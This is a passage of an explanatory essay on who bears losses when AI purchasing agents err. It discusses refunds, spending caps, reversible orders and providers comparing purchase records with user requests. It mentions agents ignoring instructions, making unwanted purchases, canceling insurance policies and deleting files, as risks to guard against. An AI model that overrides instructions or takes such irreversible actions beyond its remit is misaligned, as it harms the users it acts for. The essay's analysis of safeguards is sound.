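The same transfer happens when the provider is liable, if it recovers the cost of refunds through a flat subscription fee. The transfer shrinks only if refunds stop depending on which users notice errors.

Spending caps protect even users who don't notice an agent's mistakes. Kiplinger recommends giving an agent a separate checking account with a small balance. With $100 in that account and no overdraft, an agent can't spend $400 on a language course. It could still waste the $100, and waste more if the user tops up the account. A cap also doesn't stop an agent from canceling an insurance policy or deleting a file.

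Reversible purchases give people time to correct a mistake without having to prove whose fault it was. A provider could have its agents choose free cancellation when the extra cost is small, or hold an order for a day before placing it. This would help someone who checks their email every evening a lot, but might not help someone who checks it once a month at all.

A default cap combined with shared liability would deal with more of these problems than any single arrangement. The cap would limit losses for everyone, and the provider would pay most of any loss from an ignored instruction. Neither would help much with a recurring $9 charge that the user never spots. To cover such charges, the provider would have to look for mistakes itself and refund them without waiting for a claim. A provider that already keeps records of the user's request and the agent's purchases could compare the two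 every night.
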